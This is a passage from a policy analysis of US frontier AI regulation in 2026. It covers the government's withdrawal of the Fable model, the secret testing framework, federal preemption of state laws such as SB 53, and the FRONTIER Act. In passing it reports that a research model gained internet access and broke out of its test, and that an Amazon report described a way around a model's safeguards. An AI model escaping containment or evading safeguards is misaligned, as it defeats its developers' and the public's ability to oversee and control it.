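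According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then the Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested a new safety filter for Fable, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). About 20 organisations got access to the most powerful version. The government did not publish their names, and others had no way to apply. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

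The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

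Ball was right that the government would react, and roughly right about how. Within about two months of Anthropic's April announcement, the government restricted Mythos and then withdrew its successor.

### What acting without a statute gained and lost

The main gain was speed. The EU needs at least three months to change its compute threshold by the quickest route, whereas the Commerce Department removed two models from the market in a day. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, those months would have mattered. But the government acted after the release, when customers were already using the model in their work, so a test before release would have disrupted fewer people.

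The legal basis was weak. Anderljung and Korinek had warned in January 2024 that it was unclear what the Commerce Department could do if it learned of a dangerous model, because no existing power was designed for this. One commentator quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* called export controls "the closest thing to pulling the plug" that the government had.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains why those export controls are a poor fit for AI models. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. But the department has said that potential access is not a release, and a model's future answers do not yet exist. A control on the model weights themselves would have had a stronger legal basis. The Biden administration had written one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

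The executive order could not fill this gap. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The system now in place has therefore depended on companies preferring cooperation to a lawsuit.

The biggest loss was in openness. Ball objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so if the thresholds are classified, researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered. Neil Chilson, another policy analyst, pointed out that the order set no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered or which partners could have it, which leaves room for favouritism. Both comments appear in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, a commentary on the website LessWrong.

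Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models on published test questions. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested keeping the questions secret but letting anyone submit a model for testing. The administration keeps much more than the test questions secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls the framework secretive, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that treating access as a security matter leaves most people with little say. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers exposed the flaws in Kehoe's work on lead because he had published it, but they can't check a threshold they haven't seen.

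The record on expertise is mixed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which leads the group in charge of the framework, knows a great deal about hacking, and the Commerce Department's laboratory was able to test Fable's new filter. But Ball doubted that intelligence agencies could make a model much safer in 30 days. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

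The testing process may prove the most useful part of the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls it the scaffolding for a workable mandatory system, because it would provide a way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A conditional rule needs this, and Leicht had doubted that anyone could build a reliable test. So far the process covers only cyber capabilities, and outsiders can't judge how well it works.

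Ball had hoped that evidence would lead to a better law than SB 1047, but by December 2026 it had led to executive action that he considered a mistake. The LessWrong commentary supports the order as better than nothing, but argues that the chance to do it well had passed. SB 1047's drafters had debated clause by clause how to prevent government abuse, whereas the order gives the president enormous leverage over AI companies that a future president will inherit.

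Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that when a government keeps stretching laws written for other purposes, each workaround makes the next harder, as happens with badly patched software. They want Congress to rebuild the rules and create an expert agency.

The veto of SB 1047 is not to blame for all of this. A Californian law could not have stopped the federal government from using export controls, and the bill's compute threshold might have missed some dangerous models. An executive order can also be revoked by the next president in a day. But federal inaction before 2026 explains why officials had to use export controls when they became alarmed.

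### Has control become harder?

Many people now use AI at work, but most don't yet depend on it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. A rule that made some models unavailable for a month would annoy many employees, but probably stop few from doing their jobs.

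The companies have more to lose. Ball explains their position in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). A developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Investors in $100 billion data centres are counting on customers worldwide, and a list of approved American companies can't replace them. Data centres require large amounts of capital and specialised infrastructure, both of which Collingridge treated as warning signs.

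This pressure has already affected policy. Trump withdrew the May draft because of concerns about competition, and the final order cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. RANE warns that restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign customers. Genus and Stirling say this kind of competition makes technologies harder to control.

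The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by AI investors and executives, opposed Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. But according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and groups favouring AI safety did well.

Military dependence may be harder to reverse. Ball says that Maven, an AI targeting system, let the armed forces cut targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20. If those people have moved on, commanders could not quickly return to the old method. The Pentagon has been phasing out Anthropic's models after declaring the company a supply-chain risk, but the NSA, part of the same department, kept its contract. So the military can change suppliers with difficulty, but giving up AI would be much harder.

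There is also evidence that suggests frontier AI can be withdrawn quickly after release. It took decades to remove lead from petrol, partly because old cars had to wear out. Fable became unavailable in a day because customers use it on servers that Anthropic controls. Users noticed, and Ball complained that "your AI literally became dumber in the last week". But they could switch to other models, and the ban lasted less than three weeks. Withdrawing every frontier model for a year would be much harder.

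OpenAI showed that a developer can also stop work on its most advanced models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it paused training and evaluation of these models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI can now stop the output of a running job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Collingridge would have approved of being able to correct a mistake so quickly. But OpenAI chose to pause, and a government might not have been able to make it do so.

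Political support for control has grown since 2024. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Some companies also want stronger rules. In June, Anthropic proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The company admits that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline and that it is more confident about some parts of its proposal than others (Anthropic, 2026). Collingridge expected companies to resist control more as they grew, but so far their record has been mixed. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law but disliked the federal process that limited its own release.

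Models that run on a developer's servers are still technically easy to control, and controlling them has more public support than in 2024, though it costs the industry more each year. Downloaded models are almost impossible to control, and they will account for a growing share of the danger as open-weight models become more capable.

### Premise by premise

By early December 2026, no model had leapt from harmless to catastrophic. Models became dangerous in cybersecurity quickly but over several visible steps, and the worst known consequences were break-ins and a rise in familiar kinds of attack. This evidence favours Ball, though it does little to rule out a leap in biology. It also suggests that governments could have used the steps to prepare if they had been measuring them.

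Ball underestimated the risk of losing control of AI models. Several of the most careful and best-funded developers failed to contain models during tests, and attackers got hold of capable models through resellers and open weights. The known failures were limited and the developers regained control, so these failures were less severe than his opponents feared. But his main reassurance, that companies monitor their customers, did not cover models still in testing.

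**Government indifference.** Ball was right that governments would act, so the premise that they are indifferent, as he stated it, is false. Three states passed laws before the summer's break-ins, and the federal government removed a model from the market within hours. His opponents can replace "indifferent" with "unprepared", which the events of 2026 support much better. The federal government was willing to act but lacked a suitable law and an open test, and six months after the executive order it still had not published the rules it was applying.

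## Federal preemption: can early state laws survive?

The federal government had no frontier AI statute in 2025 or 2026, but it spent much of that time trying to remove the states' laws. Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to override almost any state law on AI, though by December 2026 it had overridden none. The attempts are still a test of early lawmaking that the EU's experience can't provide, because a state can lose even a good law that it keeps up to date.

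### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, members of both parties and Republican governors objected, citing child safety and states' rights. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

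Some supporters wanted the delay itself. Thierer, the critic of precautionary regulation, had called in 2024 for a "learning period" in which governments would hold off writing AI rules until they understood the technology better. This would make Collingridge's information problem grounds for a legal bar on acting. Supporters also wanted a single national market. A developer sells the same model in every state and can't easily train a separate version for each, so the strictest state may set the rules for everyone, while small companies must track fifty legislatures.

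The single-market argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for state AI laws in general. States have passed hundreds of AI laws, on subjects from election deepfakes to hiring software, but only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the transparency provisions of all three substantially identical.

A worse weakness in the argument for waiting was that the moratorium provided no way to learn during the delay. It would have created no federal duty to report incidents and would have stopped states from imposing one. In the two-period example, the moratorium would have made both a timely warning and effective late control less likely.

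Opponents also thought ten years was far too long. Amodei argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that AI could change the world within two years. Others complained that the ban would bind Congress itself, although Congress can repeal its own statutes. The ban would have changed what happens when Congress is deadlocked, as it often is. States can act during a deadlock if there is no moratorium, but under the ban there would have been no new rules until 2035, and companies that already had the freedom they wanted would have had little reason to bargain over a federal law.

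California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the moratorium would have had more than nine years left.

At Trump's urging, Republicans tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but dropped it in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in". It also describes a $150 million lobbying fight over preemption.

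### Executive action and the fall of Colorado's law

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order only directs the federal government's own work and cannot cancel a state law, so this one put indirect pressure on the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a new Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and a rule making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the onerous laws by 11 March 2026, but it had not released a list when the Justice Department first went to court in April, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes.

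In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It argued that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", so states should not regulate it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting consumers and children, and could decide how their own agencies used AI.

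Colorado's AI Act was the only state law that the executive order named (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Passed in 2024, it was the first broad state law on high-risk AI. It would have required companies to guard against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and objected to its exception for algorithms that discriminate to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

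No court decided whether that was right. The parties agreed to suspend enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law. It mostly requires companies to tell people when software has helped make a decision about them, explain bad outcomes and let people ask for human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

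Colorado's early law fell within three weeks of the federal government joining the case, but the lawsuit was not the only cause. Industry had attacked the law since 2024, and the legislature had already delayed it. Because it had not yet taken effect, no companies had built their compliance around it and few people had learned to rely on it. It therefore lacked the entrenchment that can protect a law as well as a technology.

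The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination. A challenge would need another basis, perhaps that requiring a company to publish its safety plans is compelled speech, or that the law burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By late November neither the commission's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling against a state AI law, and all three frontier laws were still on the books.

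### The federal proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Duties on developers | Enforcement | Effect on state law | Expiry of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June) | Publish safety frameworks and reports on models; report incidents; undergo outside assessment | Fines of up to $1 million a day; no clear power to stop a model | Bars laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | After three years |
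| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Similar, with yearly audits, and continuing assessment by licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; Commerce Department can suspend a model | Bars "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting | None |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Government can block certain models; companies can challenge it in court | Overrides state AI laws, to an extent not yet public | No text published |
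| Anthropic's bill (leaked in October) | Safety evaluation, by evaluators who need no licence | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic promised to redraft the wording | None reported |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act (November) | Based on the July bill | Based on the July bill | Replaces weaker state laws and keeps more protective ones | None reported |

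Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered the public almost nothing in exchange for giving up state laws. Bullock, who also co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, says that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill that included preemption, and that Trahan agreed after Mythos. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that such a policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

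Bullock considers the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed by then, but would still have voted against it. He objects to the phrase "specifically regulating the development". Courts have usually considered a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. When California banned the sale of certain meat, the Supreme Court treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. A court could similarly treat a rule for chatbots as a rule about training if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override several states' laws on children and chatbots.

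The three-year limit did not reassure him either. States could not have passed new laws on AI development in 2027, 2028 or 2029, when he expects the risks to grow and stronger laws to become politically possible. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

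Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, the same week that OpenAI's models broke out of their test. It narrows the 269-page draft to frontier safety. The Act applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with heavier duties for larger developers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. These tiers resemble the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, but a developer must still pass the compute threshold to be covered.

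The Act would also replace the improvised controls of June 2026 with a legal procedure. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days after making a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order could be $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. Officials could not use any other law to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they might still be able to use them for a different stated purpose.

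Mistakes are easier to correct under this power than under the one the administration used against Fable, because every order expires and the government has to give new reasons to continue it. A mistaken order could still keep a model off the market for weeks before a court reviewed it, because courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the order became final.

No official text of the Senate draft exists. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of talks between Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should test the models. Politico published Anthropic's bill on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates said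 the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress, and that Anthropic admitted its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

### A floor or a ceiling?

A state law can strengthen a later federal one or limit it. It can give Congress a model to improve on and something to trade, since companies that dislike dealing with several states will accept federal duties to avoid it. The state law then raises the federal floor, the minimum that every developer must do. But Congress can also adopt the state's modest standard for the whole country and forbid any state to exceed it, which turns the state law into a ceiling. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the June draft for doing this, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

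Congress has overridden some early state laws and left room for others. In 2003 California passed a law requiring companies to get people's permission before sending them advertising by email. Just before it was due to take effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode California's rule and let companies send such email until the recipient objected. California also regulated car exhaust before Congress did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits, but it let California apply for permission to set stricter ones.

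The duties in the 2026 drafts support the hopeful account. Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53. The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's thresholds for compute and catastrophic harm, and adds much of what California had given up, including outside audits and a power to stop a model. It also fixes the flaw that kept the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53, by making loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt.

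The rules would also be easier to update, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one, but a federal agency with rule-making power could, if its leaders wanted to use that power. Its position would be roughly that of the EPA when it set the permitted grams of lead per gallon.

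The same bill supports Carson on what the states could do next. Its preemption clause covers disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, the subjects on which the states have already legislated. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. Unlike the preemption in the June draft, this clause would never expire.

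States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations", but the bill doesn't define "new". The sponsors plainly mean to displace SB 53, the country's first frontier safety law. California could answer that SB 53's obligations are older than the federal Act and so are not new. The law's survival might therefore depend on how that word is interpreted.

A larger problem is that, under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could write rules such as incident reporting for small developers. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If a company built a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would be outside the federal law, and the department could not bring it in. A state could not require the company to report incidents either, because the preemption clause applies to developers of any AI model,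 however small.

The clause would bar some of the recommendations that Newsom published in November, including wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing. It seems not to cover others, including a state power to shut down a dangerous model and a cap on recursive self-improvement. California might therefore lose its mild rules but keep the right to pass severe ones, though companies would probably argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal procedure. The June draft would have barred states for three years from capping how companies train their models.

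The drafts raise the minimum requirements for developers while limiting what states can require. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how well the federal rules would keep up, and the FRONTIER Act is mixed on this point. The department could improve the content of safety frameworks, but it could adjust coverage in only one direction. Bullock worried that the June draft might lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely". The FRONTIER Act preempts a narrower range of laws, but its preemption is permanent, which makes that worry more serious. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, called the bill "only the first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office. A second step would need another act of Congress, which would not face pressure from new state laws on the same subjects.

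It is harder to say how much the state laws improved the federal offer. In 2025 Republicans offered nothing in return for ten years of preemption, but by July 2026 their leading negotiator was offering audits and a power to suspend models. State laws supplied much of the wording and gave the industry a reason to bargain. But Trahan joined the negotiations because of Mythos, and the July break-in gave the sponsors their best argument. Without those events, the federal offer might have made SB 53's requirements the national maximum and added nothing to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the June draft just after Illinois's bill and Trump's order on AI security, so several pressures arrived within weeks of each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the states' most ambitious bills failed while modest ones close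 to industry practice became law. A federal law modeled on the ones that passed would therefore start from modest requirements.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law considerably stricter than the bill his company had circulated a few weeks earlier. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

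The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already cover development, so the power to block training is less novel than it sounds, but the waiting period is new. It is a conditional rule that requires nothing of companies until they have a much stronger model and want to use it for this purpose. It gives evaluators time when progress might otherwise move too fast for them to keep up. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger", the measurement problem Leicht raised about all such rules.

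David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, usually by supporting requirements that they can afford and newcomers can't. Anthropic does have such an interest, as it did when it asked in 2024 for compulsory safety policies.

But the charge fits some rules better than others. A waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, and would give their competitors two or three months to catch up. Requiring every developer to obtain a licence would keep newcomers out more effectively. Under the FRONTIER Act, the most expensive duties would begin only after a company had spent $10 billion, so they would be unlikely to affect start-ups. Anthropic's leaked bill is better evidence for Sacks, since it would have removed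 some state rules while making it harder for the government to block a model. An interested party can also be right about a danger. The lead industry's consultants were wrong in 1925 because their evidence was weak, and legislators can judge Amodei's proposals by the evidence for them.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Republicans will lose the committee chairs, including the one Cruz has used to press for preemption. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).

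Trahan has already changed the terms, and a summary issued on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who decides which law is more protective. Suppose a state law requires companies to report incidents within a day but covers only those that cause injury, while the federal law allows more time but also covers a loss of control. If courts compare the laws duty by duty, companies may have to follow both, but if they compare them as a whole, the state could lose its faster deadline.

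A floor also would not give the industry what it wanted most from a federal law, a single set of rules. The bill may lose Republican votes as a result. The White House has asked for a minimal national standard that overrides state laws, and the bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to defeat his veto. Transformer's analysis of the midterms judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but noted the same obstacle.

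Trump keeps control of the executive branch until January 2029, including the litigation task force and the export controls used against Fable. But Democrats can now block a federal law that would bar stricter state rules, and Trump can veto one that would only set a minimum standard. If neither side gives way, SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it will remain in force unless a court strikes them down. Deadlock in Congress kept a bad rule on stored email in place for decades, and it may be the best protection these state laws have for the next two years.

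## A weak law now or a better one later: the advocates' choice

In 2027 the new Congress may pass a strict AI bill that Trump then vetoes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance to pass a light federal law instead. People who want much stronger rules would then have to decide whether to support that law.

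Unlike the regulator in the earlier calculation, advocates already believe that AI is dangerous enough to regulate, and they can't write the law themselves. They can only support or oppose a bill and guess how their choice will affect the next one.

### The case for a foothold law

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Salib (2025) argued for accepting the available bill despite its flaws. Dean Ball and other writers had agreed that AI could cause disasters but opposed SB 1047 or New York's RAISE Act because of drafting flaws. Salib replied that every law has vague terms and an overstretched regulator. In his view, rejecting an imperfect bill makes sense only if you can describe a better one and have reason to think a legislature will offer it. The same test applies to people who reject a bill as too weak.

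Salib was too pessimistic about Congress. He expected no federal action on AI safety soon, but two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act 13 months later. But he was right that no federal law would pass quickly, since Congress had not passed that bill by December 2026. The RAISE Act, the state law he wanted to secure, got weaker in Governor Hochul's negotiations with the legislature.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047 and helped pass SB 53. In an interview, *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass* (Qureshi, 2026), Revanur conceded that many companies were writing safety plans before the law required them. Revanur thinks the real gain is that well-resourced states are building the capacity to regulate, which they could use quickly if the federal government fails to act. So far that capacity is modest. In California, an emergency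 office receives reports and a technology department recommends changes to definitions. Winter and Bullock doubt that states can securely handle the more detailed information a serious regulator would need.

There is better evidence that an enacted law gives others a text to improve on. Illinois based its law largely on California's and New York's, and added yearly independent audits, which California had dropped. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) calls the audit requirement a first for an American state. The Illinois House approved the bill unanimously, according to *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. In this case a foothold law did lead to a better one, but in another state, and California's own law did not change.

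Legislators may also learn from a first law that regulation does not ruin an industry. In the week Newsom signed SB 53, Adam Billen of Encode said it proved that state rules need not hinder progress (AI News' *California's new AI safety law* (2025)). It was too early to know, because the law had not yet taken effect. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that companies had opposed even this modest bill as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned that it could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to an environmental law that many people blame for California's housing shortage. Less than a year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its experience of the law may have contributed to that request, but so did the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody can separate their effects.

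Companies that oppose a small law because they expect it to grow are making the same prediction as the advocates who support it. That is some reason to take the prediction seriously, though both sides could be wrong.

### What Wiener and Revanur said afterwards

Revanur also argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. The fight over SB 1047 made legislators familiar with the subject, brought a coalition together and led Newsom to appoint the working group whose advice shaped SB 53. People who sponsored a failed bill have an obvious motive to see it as useful, but the working group's role in connecting the two bills is well documented.

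SB 1047 would have made companies liable if they neglected safety testing and something went wrong. "That didn't fly," Scott Wiener said in a podcast interview, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), so he started again with the two least controversial parts of the bill. He called the first fight "exceptionally painful" and said it had cost him supporters, even though nearly 80 per cent of Californians favoured the bill in polls.

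He also said that both sides had imagined a bigger bill than the one he wrote, with opponents attacking provisions it did not contain and supporters hoping for results it could not have achieved. If so, making a bill more modest may not do much to reduce the conflict over it.

In October 2025 Wiener was pleased with SB 53 but worried that Congress would override state laws with a "watered-down" federal one. After the Hugging Face break-in, he called choosing the narrower law a mistake. Governor Newsom was more responsible for that choice than Wiener, since he had vetoed the stronger bill.

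### The case for holding out

Leicht supports transparency rules but thinks they make a poor political programme. Safety advocates tell legislators that AI may be the most dangerous technology ever built, then ask for reports and whistleblower protection. A legislator who wants to make AI a signature issue needs a solution to campaign on, and such a small one makes the warning hard to believe. Leicht concedes that many legislators will support only modest measures, but he thinks a bolder programme would attract the few who would draft bills and persuade colleagues. Wiener is a partial counterexample because, although a larger bill drew him in, he stayed committed after its veto and carried the smaller one.

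The argument about political capital is harder to assess. In December, Leicht (2024) described in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* how two years of campaigning had used up political capital. Opponents of SB 1047 had learned to work together and could quickly do so again. Some advocates had led officials to expect AI to help people make pathogens sooner than the evidence supported, and lost credibility as a result. Rules against future dangers also impose burdens immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life. Leicht adds, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, that an opponent can discredit many advocates just by looking up which side they took on SB 1047.

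But most of these problems come from asking for strong rules too early, so they count against holding out for a strong law at least as much as against settling for a weak one. An ambitious bill that fails may use up more goodwill than a modest one that passes. The opposition has also been less effective than Leicht feared. Leading the Future, the industry-backed campaign group, raised $125 million and still did poorly in the midterms. Tomorrow Together, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, won all six races in which it spent money, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Six races are too few to show much, particularly as campaign groups choose where to spend.

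A weak law can also lock in a bad definition. Winter and Bullock use SB 1047's $100 million cost test as an example. In January 2025, four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Even with that exclusion, the gap is so wide that the test would have looked outdated within weeks of taking effect.

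Finally, legislators may pass a weak law and not return to the issue. Hashim (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, against the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft would require a court deciding whether to block a model to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Any improvement would need another act of Congress, and Hashim fears that passing this one would prevent that.

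Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people understand a circulated bill to be a request, so negotiators will start from it. Asking for little is therefore risky, because others will bargain the request down further, as happened to both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

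Some advocates accept a weak law when it leaves room for a stronger one. Calvin worked for SB 1047, his organisation celebrated the much weaker SB 53, and he said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". These positions are consistent because SB 53 left every other state free to do more, as Illinois did, while a weak federal law that overrides the states would not. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI similarly praised the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan for its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state laws (ArcaMax).

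### Did weak laws grow? Drugs and chemicals

American drug law is the usual example of a weak law that grew stronger. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but let companies sell drugs without testing them. By 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by then enforced the act, wanted a new law and helped to write a bill. They exhibited harmful products they had no power to stop, including an eyelash dye that had blinded women, but the bill still spent five years in Congress.

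In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that its chemist had made with diethylene glycol, a poison. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not. In June 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

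The 1938 law was still fairly weak, because a company could sell its drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete and asking for more data, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where the company had given it to doctors for trials.

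Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill, mainly to lower prices, and his colleagues had weakened it. After the thalidomide story reached the newspapers in July 1962, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it that October. The law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it.

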